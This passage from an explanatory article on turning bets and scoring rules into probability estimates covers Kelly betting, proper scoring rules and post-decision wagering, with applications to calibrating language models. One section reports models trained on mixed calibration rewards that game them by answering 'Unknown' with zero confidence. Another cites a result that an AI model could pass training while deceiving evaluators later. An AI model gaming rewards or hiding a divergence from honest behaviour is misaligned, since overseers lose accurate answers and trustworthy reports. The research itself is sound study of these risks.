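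The right-hand side compares the bankroll after a win with the bankroll after a loss. A cautious bettor keeps the two close together, so it stakes a lot only when the probability of winning is high. *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2026) derives the version for several outcomes at any prices, in which the bettor's final wealth under each outcome it backs is proportional to (*p*/*q*)^(1/γ).

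Suppose a bettor has 100 points, can stake up to all of them, and bets 40 at even odds. It will have 140 points if it wins and 60 if it loses, a ratio of about 2.33. The table shows the probabilities implied by this stake and, for comparison, by a stake of 80.

| How the analyst reads the stake | Stake of 40 | Stake of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake over cap | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mild risk aversion, γ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
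| Kelly rule, γ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Stronger risk aversion, γ = 2 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

With a suitable γ, a stake of 40 can imply any probability between 0.50 and 1. It cannot imply 0.40, the value an analyst gets by dividing the stake by the cap, because nobody who wants more points and dislikes risk would stake 40 at even odds on an answer with a 40% chance of being right.

No value of γ makes stake over cap correct across the whole scale. For a stake of 80, this conversion gives 0.80, which lies between the probabilities for γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 and is correct for a bettor with γ = 0.63. But the same bettor would stake 60 at a probability of 0.71, where the conversion gives 0.60.

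If the odds, the bankroll and γ stay the same from question to question, a risk-averse bettor always stakes more on an answer it thinks more likely to be right. Its stakes therefore rank its answers by confidence, but the analyst cannot convert them into probabilities without knowing γ. Even Kelly's rule may be a poor default for γ. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that a bettor with logarithmic utility accepts more risk than most people do, and experiments would be needed to show whether models resemble people in this.

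### Caution and doubt look the same

Many gamblers who know the Kelly rule choose to stake only a fraction of what it prescribes, a practice they call fractional Kelly. *KellyBench* describes Benter's computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong. Benter used fractional Kelly because errors in his probability estimates would have cost him too much at the full Kelly stake.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is exactly the same as staking the full Kelly amount on a belief closer to the market price:

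$$p' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)q$$

At even odds, a bettor that is 70% sure and stakes half the Kelly amount bets 20% of its bankroll. So does a full-Kelly bettor that is 60% sure. Because the two always make the same bet at these odds, an analyst who sees only the stake cannot tell which one is cautious and which one is less sure of its answer.

Beygelzimer and colleagues offer another interpretation of the smaller stake, in which the bettor treats the price as evidence from other traders and moves its belief toward it. That makes sense in a prediction market, where the price reflects what others think, but the odds in an experiment may reflect only the researcher's choice. If a model takes long odds as a hint that its answer is probably wrong, the offer has changed the belief the researcher wanted to measure.

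A stake also doesn't show how sure the bettor is of its probability. Medo and colleagues prove that a Kelly bettor that is unsure of *p* should stake as if *p* were equal to its average value. A bettor that is certain its chance of being right is 70% should therefore stake 40% of its bankroll, and so should one that thinks the chance is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Uncertainty about *p* doesn't justify a smaller stake by itself, but it often moves the average toward 50%. For example, a bettor that starts with every value of *p* equally likely and then sees ten wins in ten tries has an average of 11/12, so it should stake 83% of its bankroll rather than all of it.

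### When shares of the bankroll are probabilities

In one betting format, a Kelly bettor's stake fractions do equal its probabilities. The bettor must divide its whole bankroll among options of which exactly one is correct, and may keep nothing back. Let *b*ᵢ be the share it puts on option *i*, and let αᵢ be the total payout per point if that option is correct. The expected logarithm of its final bankroll, relative to the one it started with, is

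$$\sum_i p_i \ln(b_i\alpha_i) = \sum_i p_i \ln b_i + \sum_i p_i \ln \alpha_i$$

The payouts appear only in the last sum, which the bettor cannot change. To maximize the other sum, it must make *p*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ the same for every option, since otherwise it could gain by moving a little money from an option with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio. Because both the shares and the probabilities add up to one, that common ratio is 1, so

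$$b_i = p_i$$

The odds have dropped out. In Kelly's words, the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets."

This agrees with the rule for a single stake. A bettor that is 70% sure the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494 puts 70 of its 100 points on that date and 30 against it. At even odds, it ends with 140 points if the date is 1494 and 60 if it is not. Staking 40 points on 1494 and keeping the other 60 gives the same results, because the 30 points against 1494 cancel 30 of the points on it. The share staked on 1494 is therefore 0.70 when the bettor must bet all its points and 0.40 when it makes a single bet and keeps the rest, although its belief and risk are the same.

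This also justifies the chip formula, but only for logarithmic utility. Suppose a bettor assigns four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, with equal payouts. With γ = 2, it would place about 40, 27, 21 and 12 of its 100 chips on them, while a bettor with linear utility would put all 100 on the most likely option.

If the bettor can keep some of its points, its stakes may also not match its probabilities. Suppose each point on the correct date returns only 1.8 points because the house takes a cut. Kelly works out the best bets for this case, which he calls a "track take". A bettor that is 70% sure of 1494 would put 32.5 points on it, nothing on the other date, and keep 67.5. An analyst who took the shares as probabilities would get 0.325 for an answer the bettor considers 70% likely.

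To make the best stake on a single answer equal the probability that the answer is correct, a researcher needs a different payoff rule, in which each additional unit staked adds more to the possible loss than the one before.

### Several bets on one bankroll

The formulas so far assume that the bettor settles one bet before it makes the next. If it bets on several answers at once, all of them may be wrong, so a Kelly bettor keeps the total below its whole bankroll. For *M* independent bets at even odds with the same probability, each stake must therefore be less than 1/*M* of the bankroll. Writing *e* for 2*p* − 1, the stake on a single bet, Medo and colleagues' exact result for two bets becomes

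$$f = \frac{e}{1+e^2}$$

At *p* = 0.70, the bettor stakes 34.5% of its bankroll on each answer instead of 40%. An analyst who applied the single-bet formula to 34.5% would infer a probability of 0.67. At *p* = 0.55, the stake falls only from 10% to 9.9%. *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* (2026) finds more generally that when the bettor's advantage is small, betting on several events at once lowers each stake by an amount that depends on the cube of the advantage, so the reduction is very small.

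The effect is large when there are many bets. By Medo and colleagues' approximation for the case where nearly the whole bankroll is staked, a bettor with ten simultaneous bets stakes just under 10% on each, whether it gives every bet a 60% or a 90% chance of winning. The single-bet formula converts the stake to a probability of 0.55 in both cases. If the probabilities differ from bet to bet, the bettor puts most of the money on the most favourable ones, so the stakes keep some information about which answers it trusts more.

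An analyst could in principle work backwards from a whole set of stakes to the probabilities behind them. The calculation has to account for every combination of right and wrong answers, and *N* bets have 2ᴺ of them. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) uses integral transforms to avoid listing the combinations, which makes it practical to find the best stakes from known probabilities. To work backwards, the analyst would have to solve for all the probabilities together and still assume that the model had worked out the best stakes for the whole set when it placed its bets.

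Settling each bet before offering the next is simpler, because the single-bet rule then applies to the current bankroll. A bettor with logarithmic utility can get the same result from simultaneous bets only if it can also bet on combinations of answers, with payouts that multiply. *Optimal Parlay Wagering* shows that the bettor's best stake on each combination is then the product of the amounts it would have staked or kept in the separate bets.

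## Payoffs under which the best stake equals the probability

At even odds, a bettor that maximizes its average score stakes either the most or the least allowed, because each extra point staked adds as much to the possible loss as to the possible gain. A researcher can get intermediate stakes by making each extra point add more to the possible loss, relative to the possible gain, than the last. With the right gains and losses, the best stake as a fraction of the maximum stake equals the bettor's probability of being right, so an analyst can read that probability directly from the stake.

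### The quadratic rule

Let *f* be the stake divided by the cap, and measure the payoffs in units of the cap. Under the quadratic rule the bettor wins 2*f* − *f*² if its answer is right and loses *f*² if it is wrong. If it thinks the answer is right with probability *p*, its expected gain is

$$p(2f-f^2) - (1-p)f^2 = 2pf - f^2$$

The derivative of the expected gain with respect to the stake *f* is 2*p* − 2*f*. It is zero at *f* = *p*, where the expected gain is *p*². Any other stake lowers the expected gain by (*f* − *p*)².

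Suppose the cap is 100 points and a bettor is 70% sure that the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494. If it stakes 70, it wins 91 points or loses 49, an average gain of 49. If it stakes 100, it wins or loses 100, an average gain of 40. If it stakes 40, the average gain is also 40.

The rule works like a series of small bets at worsening odds. The first point staked adds 1.99 points to the possible gain and 0.01 to the possible loss, so almost any bettor should stake it. The 71st adds 0.59 to the gain and 1.41 to the loss, so only a bettor more than 70.5% sure should stake it. In de Finetti's terms, the bettor buys tickets on its answer at rising prices and stops when the price reaches the probability it assigns to being correct.

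The payoff is also a form of the Brier score. It equals the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the squared difference between *f* and the outcome. Over many questions, a model's average payoff is therefore its accuracy minus its Brier score.

One weakness is that small errors in the stake lower the average payoff very little. A bettor that is 70% sure and stakes 80 loses only one point on average compared with staking 70, so it has little reason to distinguish 0.70 from 0.80.

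### The logarithmic rule

Another rule pays ln *f* if the answer is right and ln(1 − *f*) if it is wrong. The expected payoff is

$$p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

Apart from a constant, a Kelly bettor maximizes the same quantity when it must divide its whole bankroll between two outcomes, so the best stake is again *f* = *p*. Here the logarithm comes from how the researcher awards points rather than from how the bettor values money.

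Both logarithms are zero or negative, so the bettor could never make a profit. Adding ln 2 to each payoff makes a profit possible without changing the best stake, and a stake of 0.5 then pays nothing whether the answer is right or wrong. The table compares the two rules.

| Stake fraction | Quadratic, if right | Quadratic, if wrong | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
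| 0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | +0.91 | −0.49 | +0.34 | −0.51 |
| 0.90 | +0.99 | −0.81 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 0.99 | +1.00 | −0.98 | +0.68 | −3.91 |
| 1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.69 | no limit |

As *f* approaches 1, the gain levels off but the loss grows without bound, because ln(1 − *f*) goes to minus infinity. One wrong answer at full stake would outweigh any number of right ones. An infinite loss is a fair penalty for claiming certainty and being wrong, but researchers can't average it with other scores, so in practice they have to cap the stake below 1.

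Under both rules, the best stake equals *p* only if the bettor values points linearly. Lehmann (2025) notes the same restriction on proper scoring rules in general in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to pay people for honest reports. If the bettor doesn't value points linearly, the error can be large. Suppose a bettor with logarithmic utility holds 100 points and believes its answer has a 0.70 probability of being correct. Under the quadratic rule with a cap of 100, it does best to stake exactly 50, which an analyst would read as a probability of 0.50. If it held 1,000 points, it would stake about 67.

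### Paying in chances of a prize

A researcher can remove the effect of risk attitude by offering a single fixed prize and letting the bet change only the chance of winning it. Every bet then ends in either the prize or nothing, so anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it, however cautious they are.

The best-known method of this kind asks for a matching probability. It adapts a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 for finding out what something is worth to a person. As *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes the original, the person bids for an item, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the person buys at the drawn price if the bid exceeds it. The bid decides only whether the person buys, never how much they pay, so bidding below the item's true value saves nothing. Edi Karni, an economist, worked out a version for probabilities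 in 2009:

1. The bettor gives its answer and names a number *r* between 0 and 1.
2. A computer draws a number *u*, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
3. If *u* is below *r*, the bettor wins the prize if its answer is right.
4. If *u* is *r* or higher, the answer no longer matters, and the bettor wins the prize in a lottery with chance *u*.

A bettor that is 70% sure should name 0.70. If it names 0.90 and the computer draws 0.80, it has to rely on its answer, with a 70% chance, when it could have had an 80% lottery. If it names 0.50 and the computer draws 0.60, it gets a 60% lottery when its answer was the better prospect. Naming 0.70 gives it the better of the two for every possible draw. The overall chance of winning confirms this:

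$$rp + \int_r^1 u\,du = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2pr - r^2)$$

The expression in brackets is the expected gain from the quadratic bet, so matching probability gives the bettor the same incentive as the quadratic rule, but the reward is a chance of winning a prize.

Binarised scoring turns the score from a scoring rule into a chance of winning a prize. The bettor reports *f*, and the researcher awards the prize with chance 1 − (1 − *f*)² if the answer is right and 1 − *f*² if it is wrong. A bettor that is 70% sure and reports 0.70 has a 91% chance of the prize if right and 51% if wrong, or 79% overall, and no other report gives a higher overall chance. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, trace the idea to a 1961 paper by Smith and its popularity to Hossain and Okui (2013). *M Equilibrium* (2018), which measures players' beliefs in games, proves that when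 players are not risk-neutral, its own procedure can reward honesty only if every payoff is either the prize or nothing.

These guarantees assume that the bettor understands the rules. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) in which people reported more accurate beliefs when told only that honesty would maximize their expected payment than when given the full payment rules of binarised scoring. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites work on the failure of the original Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure with inexperienced subjects.

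### You name the odds, I pick the side

De Finetti's buy-or-sell price, which the bettor can also name as odds, is easier to explain, but whether it reveals the bettor's probability depends on how the other party chooses its side. If the other party tosses a coin, a bettor with linear utility breaks even on average at any odds, because its expected loss on one side equals its expected gain on the other. It therefore has no reason to name the odds that match its probability. If the other party has an opinion that the bettor can guess, the bettor can profit by naming a different price. Suppose the bettor is 70% sure of 1494 and expects the researcher to be 90% sure. It can price a 100-point ticket at 85, let the researcher buy, and expect to earn 15 points.

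An honest price is therefore the best protection against an opponent that might choose either side, but it isn't always the most profitable. Under matching probability, an honest report is also the most profitable one, because a random draw replaces the opponent.

### Training a model on a betting game

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic rule to train models. They describe confidence as a betting game in which a more confident answer is a larger bet. The model answers a question and gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10 to get *p̂*. The reward is

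$$R = \begin{cases}\ln \hat p & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-\hat p) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

They limit *p̂* to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite losses, then rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1. The penalty for a wrong answer at the top of the scale is still severe. Moving from 9 to 10 adds 0.10 to the unscaled reward if the answer is right and subtracts 4.6 if it is wrong, so a 10 has a higher expected reward than a 9 only when the model is right more than about 98% of the time.

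The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. The model writes its answer first, and the training treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence that follows. They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and separately on QAMPARI, whose questions have several right answers. They also tested the model trained on TriviaQA on multiple-choice questions from two sets it had not seen in training.

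| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| QAMPARI | 0.532 | 0.082 | 0.605 | 0.695 |
| MedQA (medicine, not in training) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA (not in training) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Before training, the model mostly gave confidences of 8 or more. Afterwards it used much more of the scale, while its accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. Calibration error also fell in four other models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, from between 0.28 and 0.53 before training to between 0.03 and 0.15 after. All had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

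A small classifier that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on Llama 3's internal activations had a calibration error of 0.019 on TriviaQA, slightly lower than that of the model trained with the betting reward. But the classifier's AUROC was lower, and it did worse on MedQA, with a calibration error of 0.210.

Members of the same group, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), later applied the reward in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* to a system that orders tests for patients with abdominal disease, so that the system could use its confidence in a diagnosis to help decide when to stop testing. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reproduced the *Rewarding Doubt* prompt in its experiments.

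The quadratic rule has been even more influential. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with one point for a right answer minus the squared error of its confidence, which is the quadratic bet. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over every possible penalty for a wrong answer, much as the quadratic bet adds up tickets at every price. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models with a version of the Brier score, without reinforcement learning, and *RL-ARC* (October 2026) again combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness.

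### A payoff in the prompt and a payoff in training

*Rewarding Doubt* prompts the model to state how sure it is, from 0 to 10, without mentioning a bet. The betting payoff shapes this stated confidence only by changing the model's parameters during training. Training makes well-rewarded outputs more common whether or not the model understands the logarithm or wants points.

When a researcher describes a payoff in a prompt, the model's parameters stay the same and the points usually aren't used for anything. The proof that *f* = *p* then applies only if the model works out the best stake and chooses it. Pal and colleagues showed that some models can calculate a best stake when told what to maximize, but other experiments give reason for doubt. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested four models in auctions where bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the other players do. The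 average bid was 2.67 below the true value. The gap widened to 3.04 when prompts asked the models what they expected the other players to do, and to 3.47 when prompts asked what the other players expected them to do. Only Gemini was largely unaffected.

A researcher could follow Danz and colleagues and tell the model that an honest probability gives it the best chance of the prize. That would probably reduce mistakes, but it would also make the bet hardly different from asking the model to state its confidence. A bet is most informative when the model has to work out the best stake itself, but the model is also most likely to choose the wrong stake in that case.

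In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training reduced calibration error much more than prompting alone. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained only to be correct had a calibration error of 0.37. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty reduced this to 0.34, while training with the quadratic reward reduced it to 0.03. On six other question sets, the errors were 0.46, 0.39 and 0.21, in the same order. The prompt didn't describe a payoff, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a clearly explained bet would work.

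In training, the reward depends on whether a grader marks the answer right, and in *Rewarding Doubt* the grader for trivia questions checked how many words the answer shared with the reference. The confidence that maximizes expected reward is therefore the probability of passing that check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that has learned to predict the evaluator's verdict can behave exactly like an honest one in training and differ from it later, on questions the evaluator gets wrong. The theorem does not show how often such training fails in practice.

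### When the bet changes the answer

So far, the answer was fixed before the bettor chose its stake. A bettor that knows about the bet in advance may choose a different answer. Pęski and Stewart give the example of someone who isn't sure which option on a multiple-choice question is right but knows that a particular one is wrong. If the payment for an accurate confidence report is large enough, the person does better by picking that option and reporting that it is almost certainly wrong.

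Suppose the best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Under binarised scoring, giving that answer and reporting 0.40 yields a 76% chance of the prize, but giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0 yields a 100% chance.

Whether a rule has this flaw depends on what it pays. Write *W*(*f*) for the payoff if the answer is right and *L*(*f*) for the payoff if it is wrong. An honest bettor expects

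$$V(p) = p\,W(p) + (1-p)\,L(p)$$

Because *f* = *p* is the best report, *V* rises with *p* at the rate *W*(*p*) − *L*(*p*). An answer more likely to be correct therefore has a higher expected payoff as long as *W* exceeds *L* at every level of confidence. In a sensible rule *W* rises with confidence and *L* falls, so only the payoffs near zero confidence need checking. The quadratic bet meets the condition, since both payoffs at zero confidence are zero and *V* = *p*². The Brier score alone fails, because at zero confidence its payoff is −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this condition.

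They also trained models to answer and report confidence at the same time, and the predicted failures appeared. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training on questions with some of the sources removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| The same, minus the squared error (the quadratic bet) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
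| The same, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| One point for a right answer, plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which was graded as wrong but earned a high reward for calibration. The two mixed rewards that failed reduced accuracy most, in relative terms, on hard questions. This fits the theory. With the squared error doubled, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever the best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With the logarithmic score added, the threshold is about 65%. But the theory did not predict how much each model's accuracy would fall. The same two rewards barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics questions but brought it close to zero on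 another.

One remedy is to use a rule that passes the test, such as the quadratic bet or matching probability. Under matching probability, an honest bettor's chance of winning is (1 + *p*²)/2, which is 58% for the answer with a 40% chance and 50% for one that is certainly wrong. Pęski and Stewart confirm that the choice of answer is not distorted by this method, which Coffman used in a 2014 experiment with multiple-choice questions. Another remedy is to give the confidence payment less weight. When Tan and colleagues divided the logarithmic score by ln 202, about 5.3, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only to be correct.

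The simplest remedy is to fix the answer before betting begins, as *Rewarding Doubt* did. Pęski and Stewart doubt that hiding the bet works with people in repeated experiments, because participants learn to expect it. A language model that starts each question in a new conversation doesn't remember earlier bets, so a researcher can keep the bet secret until the model has answered.

### When the bettor has a stake in being right

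A bet measures belief only if a point is worth the same to the bettor whether its answer turns out right or wrong. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates the problem with a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together, so she values a bet on his recovery more than her belief alone would justify.

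Paying in chances of a prize does not help. If the prize is worth *k* times as much to the bettor when its answer is right as when it is wrong, the best number to name is

$$r = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

With *k* = 2, the woman names 0.18 instead of 0.10, and a bettor that is 70% sure names 0.82. An analyst who sees 0.82 cannot tell that bettor from one with *k* = 1 that is 82% sure. An earlier version of Tsakas's paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), notes that matching probability and binarised scoring are subject to the same condition, and the quadratic and logarithmic rules give the same formula.

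This could affect Prasad and Nguyen's debating models, which bet on winning debates they had been prompted to try to win. If points mattered more to a model when it won, it would bet too high even if it judged its chances accurately. Nobody knows whether a model values points this way, and it is impossible to tell from its bets alone.

Some theorists reply that the distinction between what someone believes and what they want doesn't matter, because an analyst can predict the person's future bets without it. Tsakas answers that people often need to know the belief for their own purposes. An investor who asks an expert about house prices wants to know what will happen to prices, not how the expert would bet.

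His solution is to ask about something else that the bettor has no stake in once the main outcome is known. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. The researcher can therefore use ordinary bets to find out how likely she thinks the placebo is in each case. If she says 25% given recovery and 56.25% given no recovery, the only beliefs that fit are a 30% chance of recovery on the drug and a 10% chance on the placebo, which is the number the researcher wanted.

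For a model's answer, the equivalent of the trial could be a reviewer who has said the answer is right but has a 50% chance of being a charlatan whose verdicts are random. The researcher would ask how likely the reviewer is to be a charlatan if the answer is right, and how likely if it is wrong. The calculation assumes that the bettor updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Tsakas describes how to correct for people who don't, but the correction requires more data on how they update.

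## Loss aversion and risk attitudes in people and in models

A loss-averse bettor turns down some bets that would earn it points on average. Suppose it gives each point lost λ (lambda) times the weight of a point gained and otherwise values points linearly. At even odds, a stake of *s* points is then worth

$$ps - \lambda(1-p)s = s\,[\,p - \lambda(1-p)\,]$$

to it, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

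With λ = 1 there is no loss aversion and the threshold is 0.50. With λ = 2 the threshold is 0.67, so a bettor that is 65% sure the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494 stakes the minimum, and one that is 70% sure stakes the cap. This kind of loss aversion moves the threshold but, unlike general risk aversion (γ in the earlier formulas), doesn't produce any stakes between the minimum and the cap.

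Loss aversion also distorts the quadratic bet, in which the bettor wins 2*f* − *f*² or loses *f*². If the bettor multiplies the loss by λ, its best stake satisfies

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds an analyst infers from the stake are therefore the odds the bettor believes divided by λ, the loss-aversion coefficient. A bettor that is 70% sure and has λ = 2 stakes 0.54 instead of 0.70. Matching probability avoids this problem because the bettor cannot lose anything.

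### Post-decision wagering

Psychologists encountered loss aversion when they used bets to test whether people were aware of what they knew. In post-decision wagering, a person makes a decision and then bets a small or a large amount, at even odds, that it was right. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed this as a measure of awareness in 2007. Someone who knows she is right should bet the large amount, and the money gives her a reason to reveal what she knows. Persaud (2009) adds in *Post-decision wagering* that participants only need to understand how to place a bet and don't have to interpret words such as "confidence" or "awareness".

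Koch and Preuschoff describe the three experiments in *Betting on Consciousness*. The first involved GY, a man with blindsight. A car accident had damaged the visual part of his brain, and he could locate a light while insisting that he saw nothing and was only guessing. When the researchers asked him whether a faint grating was on the screen, he was right 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But he bet high on only 48% of his right answers, whereas he bet high when he consciously saw the stimulus.

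In the second experiment, people memorized strings of letters and then judged whether new strings followed the same hidden rules. They were right 81% of the time but bet high after only 45% of their right answers, and after 32% of their wrong ones. Persaud and his co-authors concluded that in both experiments people had knowledge they were not aware of.

In the third, people drew cards from four decks, two of which made money on average. They usually drew at least 30 cards from the good decks before they began to bet high. This delay disappeared when the researchers stopped every ten cards to ask people what they knew about the game, so the questions seem to have changed the awareness they were supposed to measure. Asking a model for its stated confidence may similarly change the bet it makes later in the same conversation.

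### The dispute over low bets

Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris objected in 2008 that a participant who wants to earn as much as possible should always bet high, since that pays more on average unless she is purely guessing. But Schurger and Sher reported the same year that only 2 of more than 100 participants always bet high, even when encouraged to, according to *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010).

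Schurger and Sher suggested that the reason was loss aversion. Betting low earns a guesser no more on average, but someone who dislikes losses may still prefer it. If GY knew that he was right 70% of the time and felt equally sure on every trial, then by the threshold formula he would have been indifferent between the two bets at λ = 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The classic estimate of λ for people is 2.25, so a man with ordinary loss aversion and full awareness of his accuracy could easily have split his bets about evenly.

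Clifford and his co-authors also showed that a model using the same sensory evidence for the judgement and the bet could reproduce GY's results. Persaud replies that if GY did use the same evidence, he used it well for the judgement but not for the bet, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. But loss aversion can explain the difference without assuming that he lacked awareness, because a wrong judgement loses him nothing unless he bets on it.

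Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested the explanation by changing the size of the bets. Thirteen people judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block. To make fairly large bets possible, the researchers paid out on only one randomly chosen trial per block. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after right answers, though they could still tell words from non-words just as well. The best-fitting model gave individual values of λ from 1.94 to 4.53, with an average of 2.74.

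A constant λ can't explain this by itself, because the threshold λ/(1 + λ) doesn't depend on the stake. In Fleming and Dolan's model, the weight of a loss also grows faster with its size than the weight of a gain does. If language models behaved the same way, raising the cap from 10 points to 100 would make them more reluctant to bet without changing their beliefs.

The larger bets mostly made people more cautious overall. But when the letters were hardest to see, the bets also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. d′, a measure of this separation, fell from 0.91 with the £1 bet to 0.50 with the £10 bet. A change in stakes can therefore damage discrimination as well as calibration. Fleming and Dolan point out that an experimenter could raise or lower a figure like GY's 48% by changing the size of the bet.

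### Wagers compared with confidence ratings

Sandberg and colleagues compared bets with two kinds of rating. Thirty-six people tried to identify shapes that flashed on a screen for 16 to 192 milliseconds. After each answer, one group of twelve rated how clearly they had seen the shape and another rated their confidence, both on four-point scales. The third group bet €5, €10, €15 or €20 of imaginary money.

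The participants mostly bet €5 or €20 and rarely chose amounts in between, roughly as the theory predicts for people who value money linearly. They also seemed reluctant to risk even imaginary money, and they knew more than their lowest bets suggested. Answers with a €5 bet were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the lowest confidence rating and 27.9% for the lowest clarity rating. Rescaling the bets so that €5 meant chance accuracy, which was 25%, would therefore have underestimated the accuracy of those answers by 17 percentage points.

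Sandberg and colleagues conclude that wagering was the worst of the three methods, but it was close to confidence ratings on one important measure. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.94 for wagers, 3.82 for confidence ratings and 6.29 for clarity ratings.

Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, used the letter-string task with 70 students. Forty bet one or two sweets on each answer, and the other thirty said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67%, but the bettors chose the low bet 63% of the time, while the others said they were guessing 46% of the time. The bets were no better than the verbal reports at separating right answers from wrong ones.

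To test risk aversion, the researchers also asked some of the students what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning £10, and then £100. Among the bettors, the more risk-averse students' bets separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with a correlation of 0.52 between the risk score and d′. The group that reported confidence in words showed no significant correlation. Both samples were small, with only 30 and 20 students.

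Dienes and Seth then tried a bet without losses. Thirty more students could bet either on their own answer or on a card drawn from two, one of which won a sweet. The choice is a coarse version of matching probability, with a single lottery of 50%. The students bet on their own answers 72% of the time, and those answers were right 75% of the time. The answers they passed over in favour of the card were right 58% of the time, so the students still didn't use everything they knew when choosing their bets.

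Dienes and Seth report a correlation of 0.04 between risk aversion and the quality of these bets, and claim to rule out any correlation above 0.11. Their sample of thirty students is too small to support that claim, since the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.39. The design gives a better reason to expect that loss aversion doesn't affect these bets, because bettors can't lose anything.

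A researcher who instead measures each person's risk aversion and corrects the bets for it may make the wrong correction if the measurement comes from a different task. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* used people's measured risk aversion to predict their bets and found that it explained only part of the effect. The measured risk aversion was also uncorrelated with the risk aversion people showed in the card game.

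### When people prefer to bet on themselves

A bet may not reveal a probability even when the bettor can't lose anything. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, had 55 students answer general knowledge questions with four options and rate their confidence in each answer from 25% to 100%. The students then chose between betting on their answer and playing a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. For example, a student who was 75% sure could draw from a bag of 100 numbered chips and win with any number from 1 to 75. For the students who played for money, either option paid $1.50 if they won and cost nothing if they lost.

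The students tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and their own answer when it was higher. If only probability mattered, they would have had no preference. The paid students had an average confidence of 60% but were right only 47% of the time, so on average the lotteries were a better bet than their own answers.

Heath and Tversky argue that people like to bet on subjects where they feel competent. Experts can take credit for a win and blame bad luck for a loss, while novices get little credit for a win and look ignorant after a loss. They found a similar preference where nobody had any expertise. Of 184 people, 67% would rather guess whether a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall tomorrow than whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. The chances are the same, but other people already know yesterday's result.

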